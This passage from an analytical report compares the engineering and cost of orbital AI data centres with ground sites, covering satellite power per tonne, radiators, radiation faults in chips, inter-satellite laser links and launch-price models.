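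| Starlink V2 mini (van Berkel) | 800 kg | 40 kW | 50 |
| Starlink V2 mini (NSDPI) | about 730 kg | 27 kW | 37 |
| Starlink V3 (van Berkel) | 2,000 kg | 100 kW | 50 |
| Starlink V3 (Forethought's power) | 2,000 kg | 50 kW | 25 |

van Berkel inferred the power from the panel area at 400 W per square metre, which assumes cells of about 30% efficiency. Forethought's figure for the V3 works out at 196 W, half as much, and fits the cheap silicon cells that Starlink uses. The lower rows are therefore more believable.

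Even these figures overstate how much computing the satellites could power, because they use the output of new panels. After ageing, eclipses and the 25% overhead, a V3 array could support only about 25 kW of computing, or 13 kW per tonne. But a computing satellite could do without the heavy antennas that a Starlink satellite carries.

At Musk's figure of 100 kW per tonne, the example satellite could weigh no more than 1,200 kg. Its array alone weighs 1,265 kg in the light case, so a satellite with separate panels and radiators can't reach that figure with silicon arrays like these. It would need arrays that produce several times as much power per kilogram as today's. If the cells didn't age, the array would weigh about 835 kg, which would leave 365 kg for the radiators, the chips and the rest of the satellite.

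### Panels that are also radiators

Gaalema and colleagues propose to save mass by combining parts. Their satellite is a sheet of square panels, each 1.7 m across with 1 kW of computing. Solar cells cover the front of each panel, a chip module sits in the middle, and the back is a vapour chamber, a thin sealed box of water. The water boils where the chips heat it, condenses elsewhere and seeps back through a wick, which spreads the heat without a pump. The vapour chamber is also the frame that holds the solar cells.

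This works because solar panels are so large. Each square metre of cells supplies 367 W to the chips, and the back must radiate that heat plus about 92 W that comes from the Earth and leaks through from the cells. One face at 35 °C can radiate the total, so the satellite does not need a hot, separate radiator. Gaalema and colleagues estimate the mass at 3.15 kg per square metre: 2.40 for the radiator, 0.52 for the solar cells and 0.23 for the chips and wiring. A satellite of 45,000 m² would supply 16 MW, weigh 149 tonnes and fit in one Starship. They put its specific power at 112.5 kW per tonne, although 16 MW divided by 149 tonnes is about 107.

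On paper, an integrated satellite can meet Musk's figure. But the design needs custom versions of every component, including lightweight solar cells that convert 27% of sunlight at about 70 °C. The 367 W is also the output of new cells. If their output fell by 8% a year, as Forethought assumes for silicon, the satellite would fall to about 70 kW per tonne after five years.

The lightest design, described in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025), is a chain of thousands of small computers strung along vertical cables in orbit. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end and centrifugal force on the upper end, so the chain stays taut and needs no heavy frame. The solar panels are angled slightly so that the pressure of sunlight keeps the chain facing the Sun. Each computer would have 2 kW of panels, a radiator of 2 by 3 m and a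 mass of about 10 kg, or about 200 kW per tonne.

That mass looks too low. The panels take 2 kg and the radiator 5 kg, which leaves 3 kg for the chips, the frame and a shield of water and aluminium about 20 mm thick. Even around a module only 20 cm square and 5 cm deep, the shield would have a volume of about 3 litres and weigh at least 3 kg, leaving nothing for the chips and the frame. The chain would also fly at 1,600 km to avoid eclipses, and Lewis's debris study estimates that the safe number of satellites at an altitude of 1,800 km is less than one.

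### Scaling to one gigawatt

A gigawatt of computing takes about 8,300 satellites of 120 kW, or 10,000 of the 100 kW satellites Turyshev uses. Neither figure includes spares. In the base case, the arrays would cover 10.2 km² and the radiators 1.5 km², together more than three times the area of Central Park in New York. The integrated design would need about 63 much larger satellites and only 2.8 km², mostly because it assumes better cells and no ageing.

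The mass depends entirely on the specific power:

| Design | kW per tonne | Tonnes per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Base case with radiators like the space station's | 7 | 134,000 |
| Base case | 23 | 43,000 |
| AI1 at 3,000 kg | 40 | 25,000 |
| Light case | 45 | 22,000 |
| AI1 according to SpaceX's page | 70 | 14,000 |
| Musk's claim | 100 | 10,000 |
| Integrated panels | 107 | 9,300 |

A million tonnes a year would therefore carry 23–45 GW of computing in the base and light cases, not 100 GW. The best single figure for AI1 is the 40 kW per tonne implied by SpaceX's filing. Cost estimates that use 100 kW per tonne give a launch cost two-fifths as high as that figure would.

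### Which steps have worked in orbit

Large solar arrays are the best-proven part of the power and cooling system. Many Starlink satellites have flown with silicon arrays, which supply about 27 kW on each V2 mini. Jin's comparison implies that the space station's arrays supply about 210 kW, but astronauts installed them in pieces over many years. Nobody has unfolded 240 kW of arrays from a single uncrewed satellite.

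Cooling is much less proven. Tom's Hardware reports that Musk answers doubts about heat by pointing to SpaceX's fleet of more than 10,000 satellites. That fleet is good evidence that SpaceX can cool a few tens of kilowatts per satellite, but a V2 mini's array produces less than a fifth as much power as the example satellite has to shed as heat. The space station sheds about half as much heat as the example, and its radiators are at least ten times as heavy per kilowatt. Forethought notes that nobody has deployed the kind of light radiator it assumes at the scale a data centre would need.

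Of the data-centre GPUs discussed so far, only the H100 on Starcloud's satellite has run in orbit. The H100 draws about 0.7 kW, a two-hundredth of the example's total. Tethers up to 31.7 km long have flown, but none carried thousands of computers, panels and radiators. The integrated panel exists only as a design.

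## Radiation, repairs and laser links: which work could be done in orbit

A satellite with enough power and cooling still has to keep its chips working for about five years with no technician on board, while fast particles from the Sun, the Earth's radiation belts and interstellar space pass through them. Large training runs would also need many satellites to work as one computer, while other work fits on a single satellite.

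### Two kinds of radiation damage

Some radiation damage builds up slowly. Each particle leaves a little electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, and over the years this charge changes how the transistors switch, until the chip fails. The energy a chip has absorbed this way is its total ionising dose, which engineers measure in rads.

A single particle can also cause sudden damage by leaving a dense trail of charge that flips a stored bit, spoils a calculation or crashes the machine. Rewriting the bit or restarting usually clears the fault, but not always. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports that proton tests destroyed one of the storage drives tested.

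Shielding reduces the radiation dose but stops few of the most energetic particles. Google's estimate of the dose in orbit assumes shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, which weighs 27 kg per square metre. Enclosing a box the size of a server cabinet would take about 250 kg of aluminium, or 5% of the base-case satellite's mass.

### Google's proton test

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Trillium, the sixth generation of Google's TPU, in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The beam was 8 cm wide and covered both the processor and the high-bandwidth memory beside it. During the exposure, the chips ran memory tests, calculation tests and a language-type model.

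The researchers expect a shielded chip at 650 km to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 rads in five years. The beam took between 45 seconds and six hours to deliver 750 rads, depending on its settings. The memory was the first part to malfunction, at about 2,000 rads, 2.7 times the five-year dose. Everything else still worked at 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested, though only one chip received that much. Accumulated dose is therefore unlikely to end a satellite's life early at 650 km. Most of Starmind's altitude bands are higher, where the radiation is stronger, so the margin there would be smaller.

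Sudden errors are the bigger problem. The table converts the test results to rates in orbit.

| Fault | Dose per fault | Faults per chip per year | In a cluster of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | about 17 rads | 9 | one every 36 seconds |
| Memory error that stops the job | about 44 rads | 3.4 | one every 93 seconds |
| Crash of the chip's system | about 5,000 rads | 0.03 | one every 3 hours |

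At the rate in the first row, a chip that answers one request a second would produce roughly one wrong result in three million answers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this error rate probably acceptable for inference, but say the effect on training needs more study.

A single fault can also cause many wrong answers. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reports that one fault made a small, unprotected image-recognition chip give 39 wrong answers in a row while it ran at normal speed.

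In training, a wrong number can enter the average that all the chips share. The easiest check, which looks for invalid values such as infinity, would catch few errors. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated faults in an Nvidia data-centre GPU and found that only about 1% of silent errors produced an invalid value. They simulated permanent defects, so the share could differ for particle strikes.

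Meta's 2024 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, attributes six interruptions in 54 days to silent errors, on 16,384 H100s on the ground. At the rate in Google's test, the same number of chips in orbit would have about 21,000 silent errors in that time. The real gap is smaller because Meta counted only errors that it noticed and that stopped the run, but orbital training would still need much more checking.

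The test used only protons, while cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, which deposit far more energy per strike and are more likely to destroy a circuit. A dose delivered in minutes can affect a chip differently from the same dose over five years. The researchers couldn't count the memory errors that the chip corrected itself, and Nvidia's GPUs may react differently from a TPU.

### Failures that nobody can repair

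Accelerators also fail often on the ground. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. Of these, 148 were faulty GPUs and 72 were failures of GPU memory, which gives an annual rate of:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1%

This failure rate matches the 9% a year that Forethought assumes for orbit. It may be too high for permanent failures, because some faulty GPUs work again after a restart. But radiation and the vibration of launch could cause failures that don't happen on the ground.

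If 9% of the chips failed permanently each year, 62% would still work after five years, and the average share working over the satellite's life would be about 80%. A satellite that needs 72 working chips at the end of its life would have to start with about 115. If only 3% failed each year, 84 would be enough. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare hardware the simplest solution, since technicians can't replace failed chips in orbit.

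Spare chips don't help if a part they all depend on fails, such as a coolant pump or a power converter. In a large fleet, losing a whole satellite has little effect on inference. Turyshev calculates that one 100 kW satellite is 0.01% of a 1 GW fleet. But in a training run, losing one satellite could stop all the others until the job restarts from its last saved copy.

A five-year life may be long enough for the chips, since companies still use the H100, released in 2022, heavily in late 2026. But computing power per watt has grown about 1.25-fold a year, so chips bought five years later would do about three times as much work with the same electricity. A company on the ground can install the new chips in the same building and sell the old ones, while a satellite's solar panels keep powering its original chips until it burns up.

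### Laser links and flying in formation

Chips that train one model have to combine their proposed changes to the model after every round of calculation, so they need fast connections to each other. A GB200 cabinet, which holds 72 GPUs, can exchange 28.8 terabits (Tb) per second with other cabinets. *AsterMind V1* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts Starlink's lasers at up to 200 gigabits (Gb) per second, and at 400 on the V3 satellites. Four of the faster lasers would carry 1.6 Tb per second, about one eighteenth of the cabinet's rate.

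Distance is the main obstacle to faster links. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. With a 5-watt laser and 10 cm telescopes, a satellite 5,000 km away receives less than two millionths of a watt. Ordinary data-centre transceivers need at least a hundred times as much. If the satellites are no more than a few hundred kilometres apart, one telescope could send 24 wavelengths at 400 Gb per second each, or 9.6 Tb per second in total. At about 300 metres, the same telescope area could hold 16 separate beams.

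Google proposes to fly satellites in tight formation. Its example has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. Each satellite follows a slightly different orbit, so the formation changes shape twice per orbit but stays together with almost no thrust. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly pulls the formation apart, but Google estimates that correcting this would take little propellant.

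So far Google has demonstrated 800 Gb per second in each direction, a twelfth of 9.6 Tb per second, using one pair of transceivers on a stationary laboratory bench. Guo and colleagues note that in orbit, vibration from the wheels that turn a satellite can push the beam off its target. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, says that Google's two prototype satellites will test laser links for machine learning.

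Even with perfect links, a formation of 81 satellites, each with the 120 kW of an AI1, would have about 11,500 H100e and 9.7 MW, under a tenth of the power of the largest known training run. At a third of peak speed, it would take nearly four years to train GPT-6 Astra and about two months to train Cursor's Composer 2.5.

In *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters*, Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026) fit 367 satellites into the same radius by tilting the plane of the formation so that it turns like a rigid wheel and each satellite keeps the same neighbours at the same distance. But the satellites begin to shade each other once they are about 38 metres across, and AI1 will be 70 to 75 metres. Satellites of that size would need nearly twice the spacing, which would cut the number to about 100. That is the worst case, because Pénot and Balakrishnan treat each satellite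 as a disc, and a long, narrow one would cast less shade.

### Eight thousand satellites against eight thousand racks

van Berkel compares 8,000 satellites of 100 kW with 8,000 ground racks of 120 kW, and treats a satellite and a rack as equal in computing power. His measure is bisection bandwidth, the data rate between two halves of a network. On the ground, layers of switches give every rack many paths to every other. In orbit, he assumes that each satellite has lasers only to its nearest neighbours, in a flat grid of 89 by 90 or a cube of 20 by 20 by 20. Extra lasers join opposite edges. The results are:

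Ground: ½ × 8,000 racks × 72 links × 100 GB/s = 28,800 TB/s

Flat grid: 2 × 8,000^(1/2) × 12.5 GB/s = 2.2 TB/s

Cube: 2 × 8,000^(2/3) × 12.5 GB/s = 10 TB/s

The figure of 12.5 gigabytes per second is the speed of a Starlink laser, 100 gigabits per second. The factor of 2 in the orbital formulas comes from the lasers that join opposite edges of the formation. van Berkel uses this factor in his results but doesn't mention it in his text. Those lasers would have to cross the whole formation, and without them both orbital figures would halve.

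The ground network has 2,880 times the bandwidth of the cube, but training on the ground doesn't use all of it, so the slowdown depends on how the time for calculation compares with the time for moving data. van Berkel assumes a trillion-parameter model that trains on a million tokens per step. At six operations per parameter per token, a step takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Running at half their peak speed, the 8,000 racks do 2 × 10²¹ operations a second and finish the calculation in 3 milliseconds.

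He also assumes that 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB in total, must cross the middle of the network in each step. That takes 1.2 seconds in the cube and 5.4 seconds in the flat grid, so training would be about 400 and 1,800 times slower, respectively, than on the ground. He puts the increase in training cost more loosely, at 100 times or more.

van Berkel concludes that inference in orbit looks promising if each satellite works alone. He considers cost-effective frontier training in orbit "not credible" within two to three years and optimistic even within ten.

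### The case against the grid

The slowdown is so large mainly because the calculation takes only 3 milliseconds. Dividing a million tokens among the 576,000 GPUs in 8,000 racks leaves fewer than two tokens for each, which is unrealistically few. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens in 1.2 million steps, or 13 million tokens a step. The figure of 12 bytes per parameter is also a high estimate, since storing each proposed change as a 16-bit number takes only two.

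Each new row of the next table changes one of these assumptions and keeps the earlier changes. The table assumes that chips can calculate while data is moving, so "none" means that the data arrives before the calculation ends. The last column replaces the grid with Pénot and Balakrishnan's design, in which some satellites only switch data for the others and each computing satellite has two lasers.

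| Assumptions | Flat grid | Cube | Switching satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Berkel's | 1,800 times slower | 400 times | 40 times |
| 13 million tokens a step | 140 times | 31 times | 3 times |
| 2 bytes per parameter | 23 times | 5 times | none |
| Lasers of 400 Gb/s | 6 times | 1.3 times | none |
| Lasers of 9.6 Tb/s | none | none | none |

Switching satellites solve the bandwidth problem but make up much of the fleet. With 12 lasers on each switching satellite, Pénot and Balakrishnan's formulas give 11,664 switching satellites for 7,776 computing satellites. Of the 367 satellites in their formation, about 200 would carry computers. They checked that the lasers would have a clear line of sight in formations with a radius of up to 2 km, but didn't test data rates.

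Training methods that need less communication could help even without new lasers. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. It matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. A saving that large would shrink van Berkel's slowdown to less than fourfold in the flat grid and remove it in the cube. But the experiments used eight groups of chips and models of at most 400 million parameters, far below the scale of thousands of satellites and a trillion parameters.

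Other corrections to van Berkel's model favour training on the ground. The usual ways of averaging on a grid send data across the middle more than once. The model also needs every satellite to hold a full copy of the trillion parameters, which at 12 bytes each would nearly fill the fast memory of a GB200 cabinet. A larger AI model would have to be split between satellites, which requires much more frequent communication. Putting eight times as much computing power on each satellite would not help, because it would leave 1,000 satellites and only a quarter as many lasers crossing the middle of the cube.

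The figure of 400 to 1,800 is therefore far too pessimistic, but van Berkel's conclusion about the next two to three years still looks right. No company has flown two computing satellites in such a formation. At the error rates in Google's test, a memory error would stop a job on 576,000 chips every 16 seconds, so the software would have to carry on after errors without restarting. His ten-year judgement is weaker because it depends more on the network figures.

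### Inference on one satellite or several

Inference needs far less communication between satellites than training does, because a model that fits on one satellite can answer a request there. *AstraLLM* (2026) therefore spreads satellites evenly round the dawn-dusk orbit instead of flying them in formation. Sending the text also takes little capacity. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's Rubin chip uses 0.213 joules per token, so a 120 kW satellite could generate about 560,000 tokens a second. At four bytes each, that is 18 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections.

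Some models need more than one satellite, and then the way they are divided matters more than the distance. Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, looked at two methods:

- One satellite reads the user's prompt and another writes the answer. The first sends its working memory, 3 to 13 gigabytes, once per request. With a laser of 800 Gb per second, the transfer takes 4–6% of the wait for the first word, and a distance of 1,000 km adds only 3 milliseconds. At 100 Gb per second, the transfer takes 24–31% of the wait.
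- Two satellites share the work on every layer of the model, so data goes back and forth at each layer for each token. For a model with 94 such layers and satellites 100 km apart, the travel time of light alone limits output to 16 tokens a second for each user. Writing 100 tokens a second requires satellites within about 1 to 3 km of each other.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a large Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on four satellites. Moving the satellites from 1 km to 100 km apart added about 1 millisecond per token if each satellite handled its own block of layers. When the satellites shared the work within layers, the time per token rose from 0.07 to 1.25 seconds, or from 0.09 to 3.75 seconds, depending on how the work was split.

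Signals also take time to travel between users and the satellite. Troch and colleagues calculate that a round trip takes about 5 milliseconds for someone directly below the orbit and 80 milliseconds for someone 10,000 km away, if other satellites relay the signal. People chatting with a model wouldn't notice this delay. An AI agent that uses tools on the ground would wait for a round trip at every call, so 100 calls in a row could add 8 seconds at the longer distance. Keeping the tools on the same satellite would avoid most of that delay.

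The relays are essential because a satellite at 550 km stays in view of one ground station for only about four and a half minutes. Guo and colleagues simulated a day of 215,722 chat requests sent through a relay network to ten groups of four satellites. The typical wait for the first word was 0.12 to 0.16 seconds. Sending each request to the least busy group gave the slowest first word but the fastest complete answers, which took 3.8 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds when requests went to the nearest group.

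### Which workloads suit orbit

*Deep Tech to Space* (2026) treats satellite images as a special case because the data is already in orbit and processing it on board needs only a slow downlink. Turyshev considers this work a credible early use of orbital computing, along with processing inside communications networks. General computing for users on the ground is harder to justify because it competes directly with data centres there.

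Some training runs are also small enough for one satellite. At a third of its peak speed, an AI1 could do 10²³ operations in about 12 days, a few hundred times fewer than Composer 2.5's training took. *Learning in Orbit* reports training a model for thermal images aboard a spacecraft, though with much less computing power than an AI1 has.

| Workload | Satellites and links | Effect of faults | Link to the ground | Done in orbit so far |
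|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Hundreds or thousands in formation, with links of terabits per second or methods that communicate far less | One fault can stop or corrupt the whole run | Large transfers of training data and finished models, but no hurry | Nothing |
| Small training runs | One satellite, or one small formation | Restart from a saved copy | Occasional transfers | Tiny models |
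| Batch inference (answers needed within hours) | One satellite for most models | Repeat the failed request | Slow and intermittent is enough | Small models on one H100 |
| Interactive inference | One satellite, or a few close together for the largest models | Another satellite has to take over quickly | Continuous, through relay satellites | Only simulations of a full service |
| Processing of satellite images | One satellite, near the camera or linked to it | Process the image again | Far less than for raw images | The main job of China's first 12 Three-Body satellites |

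## How to compare the cost of computing in orbit and on the ground

Chips are the largest cost of AI computing on the ground, and they cost about the same wherever they run. The comparison therefore depends on the other costs, which are a building and electricity on the ground, and a satellite and its launch in orbit.

### What computing costs on the ground

Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power includes $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. To add these one-off purchases to a yearly electricity bill, spread each one over its working life with interest:

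Yearly cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−years))

Here r is the cost of capital, the average yearly return that lenders and investors expect. Nishball and colleagues use 10.3% for data centres on the ground, and assume that the chips last five years and the building 15. The table uses these values to calculate the cost per kilowatt-year of IT power. It includes the electricity bill worked out earlier, at $80 per megawatt-hour, but not staff or repairs.

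| Item | Price per kW | Cost per kilowatt-year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $26,000 | $6,910 | 75% |
| Building, land and utility works | $12,000 | $1,600 | 18% |
| Electricity | | $640 | 7% |
| Total | | $9,150 | |

Free sunlight can therefore save about 7% of the cost. *Orbital AI Data Centers*, an unsigned cost model published online with its inputs, also estimates that energy is about 7% of the total cost on the ground and GPUs are 74%. Even at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, three times the price in the table, electricity would be only 19% of the total.

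An orbital data centre also saves the cost of the building, so it can save about $2,240 per kilowatt-year in total. With the same cost of capital and a five-year life, that would pay for a satellite and launch costing $8,400 per kilowatt. But investors will want a higher return from an unproven business, and Nishball and colleagues use 15% for orbital projects in 2026. At that rate the chips alone cost $850 more per kilowatt-year, and the budget for the satellite and launch shrinks to $4,700 per kilowatt. SpaceX's AI1 weighs 25 kg per kilowatt, so these budgets come to $340 and $190 per kilogram for both building and launching the satellite.

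Turyshev calculates a similar limit. At 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction together must cost no more than $250–1,000 per kilogram to match ground infrastructure at $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt. The lower end of his range is the fairer test, because Epoch AI's figure for ground infrastructure without servers is $12,000 per kilowatt. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times his limit.

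### What a launch costs

Published figures for today's launch price differ by a factor of six. Google's researchers use $3,600 per kilogram for Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket. The Economist's *Crunching the numbers* (2026) gives $3,400 for Falcon 9 and $1,500 for the larger Falcon Heavy, and says SpaceX's own cost is about a quarter of its price. The consulting firm Bain & Company uses about $600 for Falcon 9, which is believable only as SpaceX's own cost. Because SpaceX pays only that cost, it can put the same satellite in orbit for much less than a competitor that has to pay the launch price.

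Every forecast of cheap orbital computing depends on Starship, the rocket that SpaceX is designing to be fully reusable. Forethought estimates its cost per kilogram by spreading the price of the vehicle over its flights:

Cost per kg = (booster ÷ booster flights + ship ÷ ship flights + cost of each flight) ÷ payload

Forethought's figures are $60 million for the booster (the lower stage) and $30 million for the ship (the upper stage). Fuel, handling and refurbishment add $2–5 million per flight.

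| Flights per vehicle | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| Booster 10, ship one | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| Both 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| Both 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| Both 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, and the record in Forethought's report is 33. The last row therefore assumes far more reuse than has been achieved, particularly for the upper stage, which has to survive re-entry from orbit. If SpaceX kept charging four times its cost, the price would be about $200 per kilogram with 25 flights per vehicle and about $370 with ten.

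Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use a different method to arrive at $200 per kilogram. They find that SpaceX's price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. When Falcon Heavy was introduced, the price was $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched 400 tonnes. If the trend continues from there, the price will reach $200 after nearly ten doublings, or about 370,000 more tonnes. They consider that plausible by the mid-2030s. But the tonnage depends heavily on the rate of decline, and they report that other starting points give 18–24%. SpaceX would have to launch about 860,000 tonnes at 18%, but only about 100,000 at 24%.

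### Reworking Google's figure

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then compare the yearly cost of launching a kilowatt of solar power with the yearly cost of buying a kilowatt on the ground. Their example is a 575 kg version of the Starlink V2 mini, which they estimate has 28 kW of solar panels and lasts five years:

Today: 575 kg × $3,600 ÷ 28 kW ÷ 5 years = about $14,800 per kilowatt-year

Future: 575 kg × $200 ÷ 28 kW ÷ 5 years = about $820 per kilowatt-year

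The paper gives $14,700 and $810, a difference that comes from rounding. For the ground, it multiplies the price of electricity by the hours in a year and by PUE:

Low: $0.06 × 8,760 × 1.09 = about $570

High: $0.25 × 8,760 × 1.4 = about $3,070, which the paper rounds to $3,000

The paper first appeared in November 2025. TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*, which cites a version dated 17 June 2026, reports the same figures.

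If launch cost $200 per kilogram, launching solar panels would cost about as much as buying electricity. This comparison covers only a small part of the cost on the ground and part of the cost in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave out chips and buildings, and acknowledge that a like-for-like comparison would need better satellite cost figures. The next table adds the satellite and the building, using two satellite prices from *Crunching the numbers*. The higher is an outside estimate for current Starlinks, and the lower is Starcloud's target.

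| Cost per kilowatt-year, without chips or interest | Orbit | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Google's figure | $810 | $570–3,000 |
| Satellite at $5–22 per watt, over five years | $1,000–4,400 | |
| Building at $12 per watt, over 15 years | | $800 |
| Total | $1,810–5,210 | $1,370–3,800 |

The ranges still overlap, but orbit is now cheaper only if the satellite is near Starcloud's target and electricity on the ground is expensive.

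Google's figure is also too low for a computing satellite. The 28 kW is the output of new panels, and SpaceX did not design the Starlink to cool 28 kW of chips. The Starlink weighs about 21 kg per kilowatt, compared with 43 kg in the earlier base case for a 120 kW satellite. At 43 kg per kilowatt and $200 per kilogram, launch alone would cost about $1,730 per kilowatt-year. Radiators as heavy as those on the International Space Station would add $3,800.

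According to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, said in November 2026 that orbital data centres cost up to 100 times as much as ground ones. If that ratio applied to the whole cost, a gigawatt in orbit would cost $3.8 trillion, far more than in any of the published models. A ratio that large is possible only for power. For example, on Google's figures, launching a kilowatt on a OneWeb communications satellite costs $135,800 a year today, 45 to 240 times the price of electricity on the ground.

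### The published models side by side

Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space start-up Varda, runs the best-known public calculator for this comparison. According to TechTarget, on 20 July 2026 it estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $51.1 billion over five years in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. The ground estimate is close to the $15.2 billion implied by Epoch AI's figures of $12 billion for construction and $0.64 billion a year for electricity.

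Neither of McCalip's totals includes chips. Adding Epoch AI's $26 billion for servers and networking to both gives $77.1 billion in orbit and $41.9 billion on the ground. The gap is still $35 billion, but the ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.8. Two models with the same estimate of the extra cost of orbit can therefore have very different ratios, depending on whether they include chips.

Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* gives a cost of about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, or $75 billion and $17 billion per gigawatt. It then argues that the gap looks less serious beside an Nvidia figure of $100 billion per gigawatt for the most complex new sites. This comparison is confusing because the $17 can't include chips, which cost $26 per watt on Epoch AI's estimate, while the $100 billion surely does. If $83 billion of it is chips, the same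 chips in orbit would bring the total there to $158 billion. More expensive chips reduce the ratio between the two costs, but orbit still costs $58 billion more per gigawatt.

The next table also includes a model by the consulting firm BCG and an estimate from Harper's *The $200/kg Threshold*. Satellite prices exclude launch and chips.

| Model | Date | What it counts | Launch price per kg | Satellite price | Orbit against ground |
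|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCalip's calculator | July 2026 | 1 GW for five years, without chips | $500 | $22 per watt | $51.1 billion against $15.9 billion (3.2 times) |
| BCG | 2026 | 1 MW for 20 years, with chips | $1,500 | not given | $660–750 million against $230–300 million (2.5–3 times) |
| Nishball and colleagues | June 2026 | One B300 for an hour | $1,400–1,800 | about $49 per watt | $8.64 against $2.37 (3.6 times) |
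| Forethought | May 2026 | 1 GW for five years, with chips | $250, $100 or $50 | not given | $48.2, $35.0 or $30.3 billion against $36.8–42.5 billion |
| Bain & Company | 2026 | 100 MW, with chips | about $600 | not given | about 1.5 times |
| Turyshev | May 2026 | Launch and satellite, without chips | up to $250–1,000 for both | part of the same limit | A limit, not an estimate |
| *Orbital AI Data Centers* | 2026 | 1 kW for a year, with chips | not given | not given for 2026 | 4.8 times (range 1.9–9.4) |
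| Harper | not given | 1 MW, without chips | $200 | $8 per watt | $16.3 million against $10–14 million |

Computing in orbit is much more expensive than on the ground in every model that uses present launch prices. It is competitive only in models that use launch prices no customer can yet get.

### Which assumptions drive the results

The price of the satellite matters about as much as the price of the launch. McCalip bases his default of $22 per watt on Starlink, at 37 watts per kilogram, which is about $810 per kilogram of satellite. Starcloud aims for less than $5 per watt at 70 watts per kilogram, or under $350 per kilogram. Harper's figures imply about $190 per kilogram, and Nishball and colleagues' imply roughly $1,500. These prices for similar kinds of hardware differ by a factor of eight.

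*Crunching the numbers* shows that changing McCalip's calculator to Starcloud's targets cuts the orbital cost from $51.1 billion to $16.7 billion, with launch still at $500 per kilogram. Lowering the launch price to $200 brings it to $12.1 billion, less than the ground figure. However, Starcloud is estimating the cost of its own product and has flown only one small satellite. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, also argues in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that orbit becomes competitive at a launch price of about $500 per kilogram. TechTarget, citing the property company JLL, attributes much the same threshold to a McKinsey analysis of Starcloud's business model, so that figure may not be independent of Johnston's claim.

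The model by Nishball and colleagues is detailed enough that we can change one assumption at a time. It describes a satellite with 16 B300 GPUs and 30.5 kW of computing hardware. The satellite and its launch cost $3.1 million, including $1.6 million for the launch, and the servers cost another $1 million. Each row of the next table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Orbital cost per GPU-hour | Compared with $2.37 on the ground |
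|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues' figures for 2026 | $8.64 | 3.6 times |
| Launch at $250 per kg | $5.92 | 2.5 times |
| Satellite at $5 per watt | $3.18 | 1.3 times |
| Cost of capital of 10.3%, as on the ground | $2.89 | 1.2 times |

A cheap launch closes less than half of the cost gap, and a cheap satellite closes nearly as much again. These costs assume that every GPU works all the time. Nishball and colleagues then allow for 20% spare GPUs in orbit and 5% of time lost to radiation, compared with 5% spares on the ground. This raises the orbital cost in the last row to 1.5 times the cost on the ground.

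The models also assume different masses. Van Berkel uses Musk's figure of 100 kW per tonne and finds that a launch price of $200 per kilogram adds only $2 billion per gigawatt. The same launch price would add $5 billion at AI1's 40 kW per tonne, and nearly $9 billion in the base case. Radiators account for part of the difference. Forethought calculates that radiators no better than the space station's would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at $250 per kilogram and $3.5 billion at $100. Forethought's $100 case is $2.6 billion cheaper than a data centre on the grid, so the heavier radiators alone would eliminate that advantage.

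Forethought may also have underestimated the cost of the rest of the satellite. A commenter on its article objected that $4 billion would have to cover propulsion, steering, laser links, batteries, frames, assembly and testing. If those cost twice as much, the total in the $100 case would rise to $39.0 billion, above the $37.6 billion for a grid-connected site.

Bain's low premium depends mainly on its launch price. Bain estimates that a gigawatt needs about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches of 23 tonnes each, so 100 MW weighs about 2,300 tonnes. Launching that mass costs $1.4 billion at $600 per kilogram and $3.5 billion at $1,500. If the ground site costs what Epoch AI estimates, the higher launch price alone raises the premium from 50% to just over 100%, much closer to BCG's. Bain also says that launching 100 MW at $600 per kilogram would cost more than the computing hardware, but Epoch AI estimates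 that the hardware costs $2.6 billion, which is more than the $1.4 billion launch.

### Failures, chip life and the cost of capital

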